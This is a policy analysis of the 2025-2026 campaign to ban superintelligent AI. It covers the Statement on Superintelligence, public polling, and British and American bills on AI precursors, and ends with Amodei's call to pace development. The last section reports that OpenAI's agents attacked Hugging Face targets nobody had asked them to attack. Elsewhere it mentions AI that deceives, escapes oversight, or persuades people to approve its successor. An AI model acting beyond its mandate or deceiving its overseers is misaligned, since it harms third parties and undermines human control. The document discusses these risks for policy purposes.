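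Ball's argument assumes that evidence of safety can come only from the finished system. One person replied that governments ban unsafe technologies without centralising power, and that developers can prove safety in advance. Mowshowitz doesn't believe anyone could ever prove it, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most things. His standard fits the statement better than proof does, because the signatories ask for consensus, and scientists agree on a great deal that they can't strictly prove. But the institute had itself spoken of proof before Ball did, writing in publicity for its own poll that most Americans oppose developing superhuman AI until it is "proven safe and controllable".

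Ball said that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had assumed the conditions were there to win over people like Ball. Ball's preference makes some sense, because a conditional ban, unlike a permanent one, requires someone to decide when it ends. It also leaves researchers unsure how much of their current work they may continue. This uncertainty was what troubled Ball.

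The signatories disagree on whether the ban should ever end. Bengio wrote of what scientists must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry wrote that superintelligence would by definition be "a power that we could neither understand nor control", which would mean the first condition can never be met. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence completely unnecessary. Russell went furthest in the other direction, describing the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. However, the sentence they all signed contains the word "prohibition". Russell's version is close to the approval system that Hinton has compared with the licensing of medicines, while Fry's is a permanent ban. The statement's wording allows both readings, which helped gather signatures but gives governments little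 guidance.

The Statement on Superintelligence also does not specify who would judge whether a scientific consensus exists, or what share of scientists would make it broad. It is unclear whether the consensus should include scientists employed by the AI companies, who know the most about the systems and have the most to gain. The appeal that Hinton joined with 400 scientists a year later does call for a global body, Constantin reports, but its task would be to contain AI rather than to assess scientific opinion.

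Public buy-in is even less well defined. The signatories don't say which country's public they mean, how large a majority would count as strong, or whether a poll would do instead of a vote. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both criteria, and suspected they were an excuse for holding AI back more or less forever. Most inventions would have failed to meet them. But few inventors have told the public that their product might kill everyone, and it isn't obvious that the makers of such a product should have as much freedom as phone makers.

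The opposite worry is that companies could obtain buy-in too easily. Kokotajlo remembers people at OpenAI saying things like "We need to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things a person can), because otherwise the public would be angry and stop them. If Hinton is right that advanced systems will be very good at persuasion, a company might even use one to win approval for the next one.

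Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz answered that Krishnan doesn't expect superintelligence any time soon, so he should expect a ban on it to have almost no effect for years. That reply works only if the ban covers only superintelligence itself, because a ban that also restricted the research leading up to it could affect companies much sooner.

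The signatories mostly concede that the statement is vague, but say this doesn't matter. Scott Alexander, another blogger, argued that people first need to learn that others share their concern, and can work out plans afterwards. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour is far easier to regulate. Tegmark's defence is reasonable for a petition, but a bill has to define its terms, and a campaign group in Britain was already drafting one.

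### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

The British campaign began before the 2025 Statement. ControlAI, whose founder and chief executive is Andrea Miotti, started briefing British lawmakers on the risk of extinction in November 2024. It has met more than 150 of them, as well as the prime minister's office. It has met over 400 lawmakers across Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, according to its *Superintelligent AI*. The group also helps members of the public write to their representatives, and says thousands of these messages helped it win support in Parliament. In 2026 it advised on an amendment, supported by more than ten MPs, to let ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency.

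ControlAI describes superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". The Daily Mail used almost the same definition in its story on Hinton, another sign that the newspaper was working from the campaign's material.

The campaign's supporters have agreed to different things. More than 125 British lawmakers back its general statement, and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers support the campaign. In ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, the British supporters say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and ask the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". They do not ask for a ban, so a lawmaker could consistently sign in support of compulsory safety tests and vote against prohibition. The British list includes members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who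 have no vote at Westminster.

A smaller group has endorsed the Sobel bill itself. The closest available count is the letter of 11 September, which more than 70 MPs and peers signed, though signing a letter is not a vote. The House of Commons alone has 650 members. The signatories can't be added to the more than 125 lawmakers across the United Kingdom on ControlAI's list who want binding rules, because many people appear in both groups. For example, Stan reports that John McDonnell, Zac Goldsmith, Arlene Foster and Robin Butler signed the letter, and all four are also on ControlAI's list.

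Some parliamentarians brought the Statement into the British debate. Hunt, a Labour peer who served as a minister under three prime ministers, set out both of the Statement's conditions in his February article and called for Britain to lead an international effort. He cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified, as evidence that governments can agree on hard subjects. But although his title includes the word "moratorium", he ended by recommending "targeted regulation" of the most powerful models, which is a milder demand. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, was firmer. In a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, Browne (2026) wrote that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition, since no state has an interest in a technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty.

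In June, Miotti (2026) had made the same appeal to national interest in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, arguing that no country gains from building AI that could wipe out humanity. By September the emphasis was on urgency. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, described the British and American bills as a response to growing fears that AI systems would escape human control. Two weeks later, also in TIME, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act at once instead of waiting for "another warning shot", implying that there had already been one.

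ControlAI takes a stronger position than the 2025 Statement, the conditional demand that Hinton signed. On its home page, ControlAI calls for people to prevent superintelligence from being created "by anyone, anywhere", and gives no conditions under which that might change.

### What the public has agreed to

Under the 2025 Statement's second condition, anyone who wants to lift the prohibition has to show that the public supports superintelligence, which they could not do now. Public support for a ban is a separate question, and few pollsters have asked people whether they want their government to pass one.

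The best evidence comes from the poll that the institute published with the Statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports an online survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The pollsters described "superhuman AI" to respondents as systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, a definition very close to the Statement's. They added that companies including Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, that supporters expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks.

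Thirty percent of respondents said superintelligence should never be developed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. Bryson Gillette calls this combined 64% "not bought in". Only 16% were "bought in", meaning that they would leave development to normal business processes or have it happen as quickly as possible, and another 16% were ambiguous.

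The poll shows real support for something like the 2025 Statement, and nearly half of those supporters want something stricter. But an interested party published the poll, and its description included the claim that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which may have made respondents more cautious. The pollsters also asked what should happen to a technology, which is easier to answer than whether to support a law that might eliminate jobs or let China take the lead.

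Tegmark overstated the result when he said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently subtracted the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible" from 100%. The other 95% included people who were unsure or gave ambiguous answers, and the roughly 11% of respondents who were content with normal business development. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents the same 5% as the total support for the status quo, though many people would say that the status quo is normal business development.

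Respondents to the survey rated several policies separately and could support as many as they liked. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and an immediate pause until safety is proven had 64%. Among the respondents who knew least about what AI can currently do, 39% supported unrestricted development, even though heavy regulation was that group's most popular policy. Some respondents apparently agree with most policies they are asked about.

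Of those who scored highest on the same knowledge test, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. This counts against the idea that people fear AI only out of ignorance. Among people who work in AI, however, 52% supported unrestricted development.

The survey also roughly shows who people think should decide. International scientific organisations ranked first, national regulators a close second, and AI companies fourth. A body of scientists would therefore be the most popular judge of whether a consensus exists, though people with the least knowledge preferred the companies.

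Many more polls had been published by September 2026, but they mostly measured worry about AI or the wish for a slower pace. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Among Democrats, 76% thought AI was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Hinton shares that goal with many opponents of a ban.

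Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found greater alarm. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted that Americans were still much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether AI makes people feel more concerned or more excited, while YouGov asked about human extinction in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

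| Poll of US adults | Subject of the question | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, Sept.–Oct. 2025 | How superhuman AI should be developed | 64% never, or only once controllable and safe | Support for a prohibition |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited | General worry |
| AP-NORC, Sept. 2026 | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Discontent with the pace |
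| Quinnipiac, Sept. 2026 | AI as a threat to human survival | 73% concerned | Worry about extinction |
| Quinnipiac, Sept. 2026 | Independent safety standards for AI companies | 86% in favour | Support for regulation |
| CBS News, Sept. 2026 | Slowing or stopping AI development | Slow it, but don't stop it | Support for a slower pace |
| YouGov, 2026 | AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned | Worry about extinction |

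AP-NORC and Bryson Gillette both report a figure of 64%, but this is a coincidence. Someone may think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs or electricity bills, without ever having heard of superintelligence. The CBS result is less damaging to supporters of a ban than it seems, because a person could reject stopping all AI development and still want to outlaw superintelligence, as the 2025 signatories do.

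Most Americans in a Politico poll thought AI could destroy humanity, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). This is further evidence of worry, though someone could hold that view and still consider the outcome very unlikely.

Worry about AI has grown unevenly over time and across political groups. In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and was also 52% in 2026. In YouGov's surveys, the share worried about human extinction from AI rose from 42% to 61% among liberals after 2023 but hardly changed among conservatives. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Bannon and Rice both signed the 2025 statement, but their parties' voters may be diverging in how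 they view the danger it describes.

British opinion on a ban is harder to judge. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed about 2,300 adults for ControlAI, and TIME reported the following month that 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. The result supports the position of ControlAI, which paid for the survey, and predates the Sobel bill by well over a year. "Smarter-than-human" also covers AI less capable than superintelligence, so some respondents may have wanted a wider ban than the one now before Parliament, and others may simply have disliked the sound of it.

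## What the proposed laws would prohibit

The Sobel bill in Britain and the Sanders-Casar bill in the United States would both outlaw superintelligence, which nobody has built. Both also have rules on precursors, which are resources, skills or research aims that might lead to superintelligence. Those rules would affect companies much sooner, because several already have agents that can break into computer networks or help design the next model.

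Both bills are stricter than the 2025 Statement that Hinton signed. ControlAI's draft of the Sobel bill has no conditions for lifting the ban, and Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban. Under either bill, a scientific consensus on safety would not lift the ban; legislators would have to change the law. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) objects to the American bill partly for this reason. He accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary but opposes a permanent ban in one country alone.

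### How the Sobel bill defines superintelligence

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has 42 clauses. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped write it, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft predates the bill's introduction in September 2026, so the text Parliament prints may differ in places. It also contains some minor errors, such as clause 20 setting a fine for an offence under clause 13(7) when the offence is in clause 13(9).

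Under clause 3, an AI system is a superintelligence if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't mention intelligence, so at least on paper it would exclude a system that surpassed every living scientist but could not resist the police. It might also cover a narrow program that could only paralyse police and military networks.

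The Home Secretary, who is responsible for the police and the security service MI5, would be the minister in charge, rather than the technology secretary. That choice makes sense if superintelligence is mainly a threat to national security, as Sobel presented it in PoliticsHome.

The test in clause 3 is what a system can do, regardless of who controls it. Even an obedient system would meet that test if someone could use it to disable the army. The ban also binds the Crown, so British intelligence agencies couldn't build such a system for their own use.

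Sobel and ControlAI had used a different definition in an earlier amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to be capable of all three, so an obedient one would probably not qualify. The loose definition did less harm in that amendment, which covered only emergency shutdowns of data centres, because nobody would have gone to prison for building a system that met it.

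A prosecutor would find clause 3 hard to use because jurors would have to decide, probably on the evidence of secret tests, whether a system that had never attacked anyone could defeat the British state. A developer starting a project could hardly know whether the system would be that capable. The draft therefore restricts the steps that might lead to such a system, which are easier to observe.

### Resources, skills and accelerants

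Clauses 4 to 6 divide these steps into three groups. The Home Secretary has to list certain items in each group and may add others later.

| Precursor | What the Home Secretary must list | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Compute | Suppliers keep records and report suspicious use |
| Skill | Breaking into networks; manipulating people; acquiring money; developing weapons and other high-risk technology | Developers take precautions against improving it |
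| Accelerant | Automated AI research | A complete ban |

The draft sets no limit on how much compute anyone may use. The largest suppliers, probably cloud companies, would have to keep a register of their customers, recording how much compute each one used and, as far as the supplier knew, for what purpose. Every supplier would have to report any customer it suspected of breaking the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering.

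A skill counts only if an AI system can exercise it without people meaningfully controlling how it gets its result, though they may supply resources or carry out its directions. The draft therefore covers an agent that finds its own way into a network, but not a program that helps a human hacker type faster. Manipulation means getting people to do things that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm. A system that only persuaded people to voice an opinion would not count, because the draft excludes expression that the European Convention on Human Rights protects.

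The Home Secretary would have to make rules on how developers avoid improving these skills. For example, developers would filter their training data and make sure that training didn't reward the listed skills. They would also have to manage other abilities that could carry over to those skills. This last rule may be the most demanding, since a model that gets better at finding software faults to repair them probably also gets better at exploiting them.

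Before making the rules, the Home Secretary would have to show Parliament which dangers each precaution addresses and why the precautions are no stricter than necessary. A review would follow at least every six months. These requirements would give developers some protection against excessive rules, although the Home Secretary would write both the rules and their justification.

Clause 14 bans automated AI research outright. Clause 6 defines this as work aimed at enabling AI systems to carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy", and lists many examples, from choosing hypotheses to designing chips. A system has material autonomy if it influences the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person specified or approved them before each important stage.

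A company could comply with clause 14 by having a researcher approve each stage in advance, even if agents did all the experiments. The drafters discount "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when defining skills, but the definition of material autonomy has no such wording, so an employee approving each stage without reviewing it might be enough. Parliament could close this gap by using the same test in both definitions.

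Clause 14 is also unclear about companies that only use an automated researcher built by somebody else. An accelerant is a research *objective*, but the offence consists of *activities* that fall within its description. A company trying to build an automated researcher clearly pursues the objective, but a company that only uses one might not.

### The offences of intent and recklessness

Clause 7 makes it an offence to develop a superintelligence intentionally, or to help bring one about. Clause 9 adds offences of deploying and operating one. There is no express exemption for a laboratory that runs a superintelligence only to test it.

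Under the second subsection of clause 7, helping to bring about a superintelligence includes any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill. Someone who deliberately trains an agent to break into networks could therefore commit the most serious offence in the bill without wanting to build a superintelligence or believing that anyone could. It is no defence that the work was meant to do good, followed a voluntary code of practice or was part of research with another purpose.

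Under this draft, a person is reckless if there was a substantial risk that their activities would develop a superintelligence or help to bring one about, and they ignored the risk or went ahead despite it when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have. English criminal law usually treats people as reckless only if they knew of the risk they were taking, but this draft could make a developer guilty even if they had never thought about the risk.

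Clause 8(2) makes the first element much easier to prove. Once a developer's work has led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, the court presumes that the risk was substantial. The clause doesn't specify whether the developer may rebut the presumption with evidence. The next subsection, on developers who break the rules on precautions, does make an exception for "evidence to the contrary". A prosecutor could argue from this difference that the presumption in 8(2) cannot be rebutted. A court would probably be reluctant to accept this when the sentence could be life imprisonment, but Parliament could settle the matter with a few words.

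Even with the presumption, the prosecution must still show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently. The court must consider any extra precautions the developer took to *prevent* a superintelligence, but precautions against what a superintelligence might do once it existed don't count. A company could therefore spend billions on alignment and get no credit for it at this stage of a trial. This follows from the purpose of the ban, but it gives companies less reason to do the research that Hinton most wants done.

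### Penalties and inspections

An individual who commits one of the superintelligence offences could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above £180 million. A start-up with a turnover of £5 million could be fined more than three years' revenue. If the offence continues, the court may add a daily fine of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover.

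Clause 18 applies the same penalties to automated AI research. A researcher who let an agent plan its own experiments could receive the same sentence as someone who had released a superintelligence. Judges would probably sentence the two differently, because they must consider the offender's role, seniority, precautions and cooperation.

After a conviction, the court must also order the forfeiture and destruction of the relevant models, data, code and hardware, unless investigators need them as evidence. For a company that had spent several billion pounds on a model, losing it could cost more than the fine.

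Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and operate a company's AI systems themselves. They could bar the company from watching the tests or keeping the detailed results. ControlAI gives no reason for this in the draft, but a developer who knew the test questions could train a model to pass. Hinton has raised this danger about evaluations generally.

The Home Secretary could suspend a company's work if the company had broken the law, or seemed likely to, and the work might contribute to a superintelligence. Under clause 29, the Home Secretary could also issue an emergency direction, even if the company had broken no rule, when a precursor skill in one of its systems had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security. The Home Secretary could then order the company to stop using the system for up to six months, and could renew the order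 after giving Parliament reasons. Anyone who disobeyed without a reasonable excuse could face up to two years in prison.

This power is broader than the kill switch in the earlier amendment because it can apply to a single model or activity as well as to a data centre. It is also the part of the bill that could most easily become law without the rest, since a government that rejected the ban could still want the power to stop a dangerous system quickly.

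### A British company trains a better hacker

Suppose the bill is law and the Home Secretary has made the necessary regulations. If a company with a worldwide turnover of £20 billion trains an agent in Britain, and the agent becomes much better at breaking into networks without human help, several offences might apply.

| Offence | When the company would be guilty | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionally helping to bring about a superintelligence | It set out to improve the agent's hacking | £2 billion, plus about £2.7 million a day |
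| Doing so recklessly | The improvement was a side effect, and a reasonable developer would have acted differently | The same |
| Failing to take precautions | It broke the rules on training without a reasonable excuse | An amount that the Home Secretary sets |
| Automated AI research | AI systems directed the work without prior human approval | £2 billion, plus about £2.7 million a day |
| Deploying or operating a superintelligence | The agent met the definition in clause 3 | The same |

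The £2 billion fine is 10 per cent of the company's £20 billion turnover. The daily fine is 5 per cent of average daily turnover, which is about £54.8 million (£20 billion divided by 365), so it comes to about £2.74 million. Over a full year, daily fines would add £1 billion. Under clause 10, though, a company commits a new offence each day it continues, so a prosecutor might seek a new £2 billion fine for every day. The separate provision for daily fines suggests that the drafters didn't intend this.

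The company's liability depends largely on why it trained the agent. If it wanted to sell a tool that tests banks' defences by attacking them, it deliberately improved a precursor skill. It couldn't defend itself by showing that the tool had made the banks safer, because the draft has no exemption for defensive security work, even though companies need to find weaknesses before they can repair them.

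If the company was only trying to produce a better programming agent, the prosecution would have to rely on recklessness. The court would presume a substantial risk because the agent's hacking had improved. The company could reply that it had followed the rules, tested the agent during training and stopped as soon as the results looked dangerous, as a reasonable developer would. It could also dispute that the improvement was material. Clause 13 defines "material" by whether an expert would see a meaningful increase in ability, but only for that clause. A court trying a recklessness charge might use that definition or choose another.

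The company's engineers and executives could also face charges. Clause 22 gives individuals a defence, but they must show that they did not intend to take part in anything that might amount to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who read the test results and carried on would fail the second requirement.

An accidental improvement might not lead to prosecution. The Home Secretary would have to set up a self-reporting scheme so that developers who took the required precautions would not be afraid to report an unexpected result. But the Act would take effect three months after the bill becomes law, and the deadline for the scheme is six months after. For up to three months, a developer might therefore have good reason not to report such a result.

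### The same company trains it abroad

If the company moved the whole project to Texas, with American staff and computers, it would commit no offence in Britain. Clause 38 covers an activity only if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom.

A company such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, probably could not avoid the law just by renting a foreign data centre. If engineers in London chose the data, designed the training and ran it remotely on servers in Texas, they would still be doing a substantial part of the technical work in Britain. A London board that only approved the budget for a wholly American project would be a harder case. Courts may consider approval and funding when deciding who controls activities in Britain, but clause 38 protects a company whose activities take place wholly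 abroad.

The company could then bring the finished agent back. Deploying an AI system in Britain would be an offence only if the system were a superintelligence, and a better hacking agent need not be one. British customers could therefore use an agent whose training in Britain would have been a crime. The Home Secretary could still issue an emergency direction to a company operating the agent in Britain, but only after the agent had arrived.

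ControlAI describes the British bill as a first step towards an international agreement. Clause 32 would require the Home Secretary to seek a treaty that prohibits superintelligence worldwide, restricts its precursors, and includes inspections and measures to persuade other countries to join. The Home Secretary would also have to convene or co-host a meeting of ministers from several countries every six months and report to Parliament each year. Sobel has pointed out that Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, which would provide an occasion for one of these meetings. A court could perhaps rule that a minister had not tried to obtain a treaty, but British law cannot make other governments sign one.

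### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, they said they wanted to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control".

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September, proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the introduced text as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The earlier definition could arguably cover a chatbot that writes, translates and does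 arithmetic only about as well as most people.

A system would also count as a superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This resembles the Sobel bill's definition, except that the system must threaten humanity and not just one country's institutions. Because meeting either part of the American definition is enough, a system could be illegal for being better than people at most tasks, even if it posed no threat to anyone.

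The bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI. Stan reports that this means systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Ten thousand chips, each carrying out a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach that number in about 12 days. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used roughly twice that many operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The pause would therefore affect every leading American developer.

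The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Developers would then need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before starting work and obtain approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This resembles the licensing of medicines, a model Hinton has recommended for AI. Seeing plans early would let officials object before a company had built anything dangerous. But a government that disliked the rules could prolong the pause for years by not hiring staff for the department.

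People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the authorities dissolve the company. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

### Whether the American bill would make existing AI illegal

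Like the Sobel bill, the American bill has rules on precursors, but they apply to systems that already exist. In *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), written for the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, get round restrictions to hack into computers and modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them.

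Schlangen argues that the bill would ban current models if its sponsors have described them accurately. In their September press release, Sanders and Casar said that these models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions.

The sponsors could answer part of this by pointing out that the bill refers to automating "the process" of AI research, which a court might take to mean the whole process, from the first idea to the finished model. A system that writes code and runs experiments under a researcher's direction would then not have this trait. But one trait is enough, and current chatbots can deceive people, so the bill would still cover them however narrowly a court read the other traits.

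The ban on possession would also apply to many others besides the large companies. Universities, small businesses and hobbyists have their own copies of open-weight models, because the developers publish the files needed to run them. The ban on funding could apply to investors.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. His statement is true of the pause, which covers only systems above the compute threshold, but doesn't address the separate ban on systems with a listed trait. The sponsors' summary has a better answer. It gives the new department the job of supervising "the removal of dangerous capabilities", so the owner of an existing model would repair it instead of going to prison. But developers have no reliable way to remove a general ability such as deception from a large model, and they would be breaking the law while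 they tried unless it gave them time.

The sponsors may also be less troubled by the objection than Schlangen expects. Sanders compared the industry to a driver racing towards a cliff and said, "You hit the brakes." Someone who believes that can accept a law that would stop some existing systems. It would still be better for the sponsors to say so openly than to leave companies to discover it from the definitions.

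Schlangen's more general complaint is that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for any harm they had done. On its own this is a weak objection, because governments already restrict explosives and nuclear material before anyone misuses them. If Hinton is right that people would get no second chance after losing control, a law that applied only after the harm would be useless. But the comparison doesn't justify the breadth of the list. Unlike enriched uranium, which has few everyday uses, the ability to deceive comes with the ability to write a convincing story.

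Reason also objects that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The same is true of the Sobel bill, but it is less open to the charge of making existing AI illegal, because its offences cover work that improves a precursor skill, not possession of a system that already has one. A British company could keep using its current models as long as none of them met the definition of a superintelligence. Developing its next model might be an offence, however, because improving a model's coding could also improve its hacking.

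### Casar's narrower proposal

The American bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Several employees of leading AI companies supported it, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer. Some AI safety campaigners did not fully support it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar for acting but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

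By November 2026, Casar was discussing a narrower measure. Schlangen reports that Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said a "skinny bill" on the subject would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract some Republicans. The restriction he described would last until people had better control of the situation, which makes it closer to the conditional ban in the 2025 Statement than to the permanent ban in his own bill.

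The election has improved Casar's position. *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* (Birenbaum, 2026) reports that he will again lead the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which has more than 100 members, and will meet the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, every week. The existing bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. Trump is unlikely to sign, since he told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

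A narrower bill would still need to define recursive self-improvement. When an interviewer asked how a ban on it would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, but Schlangen found that the bill uses the term only once and never defines it. The British definition of automated AI research is much more detailed and could serve as a starting point, although Congress would have to decide how much human approval is enough. Companies could comply with very little change if the law required only one signature at each stage, but requiring people to understand and direct every experiment would slow research a great deal.

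### Defining superintelligence by effect, capability or compute

The two bills and the earlier amendment show how hard it is to legally define something that doesn't exist yet. Legislators can define superintelligence by what it could do to people, how well it performs or how much computing went into it.

| Basis of the definition | Example | When officials could apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
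| Effect | Power to defeat the state's authorities, in the Sobel bill | After dangerous tests, if at all | Very hard to prove |
| Capability | Better than people at most tasks, in the Sanders-Casar bill | During or after training | Depends on the choice of tasks and people |
| Compute | 10²⁵ operations, for the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill | Before training | Measures effort, not danger |

A definition based on effect comes closest to what Hinton fears. It would exclude a harmless system, even one that was brilliant at chemistry. But a developer can't know in advance whether a system will meet the definition, and the most convincing proof would be the disaster the law is supposed to prevent. The Sobel bill therefore relies heavily on precursor skills, which researchers can test earlier and more safely.

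Capability is easier to measure, because researchers can give AI systems and people the same tasks. People can still disagree about which tasks count and whether to compare the systems with average adults or leading experts. A system might pass every written test and still be unable to run a small business for a month. A law that used leading experts and nearly all tasks as its standard would be close to the usual meaning of superintelligence, but it might take effect too late to stop anything.

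Compute is a useful measure because a company can estimate it before training begins, so everyone knows where the line is. LawAI, a research institute that studies the law of AI, defended thresholds in comments on a Californian report. It argued that most characteristics vary by degree, but governments draw lines in every other field, and thresholds help keep rules narrow and proportionate. It also warned that a fixed number may become obsolete as chips and training methods improve. For example, if better methods halved the computing required each year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations would fall below the 10²⁵ threshold after about three years and four months. A compute threshold can also catch a large but harmless model and miss a small, dangerous one.

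Another American bill combines two of these approaches. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, sponsored by the Republican senator Josh Hawley, would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, which companies would have to join if they trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials would then look for systems that can work on their own for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains and perhaps modify themselves to escape control, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A rough threshold is easier to defend here because a company included by mistake would undergo an unnecessary evaluation, while misclassifying a project under the Sobel bill could send an engineer to prison for life.

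## The case for an agreed slowdown

On 12 September 2026, four days after Sobel introduced his bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a milder proposal in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly, under outside supervision, so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan sets no point at which development would have to end.

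Pressure had been building inside the industry. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Earlier in the year, staff at AI companies had signed an open letter asking for ways to deliberately pace frontier AI development. Amodei signed it, and so did Dean Ball, who had strongly objected to the 2025 Statement (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). A slowdown can evidently appeal to people who reject a conditional ban.

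### What the extra time is for

In 2023, Amodei thought the idea of a pause made little sense, but he says two things have changed his mind about slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. He thinks the systems could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

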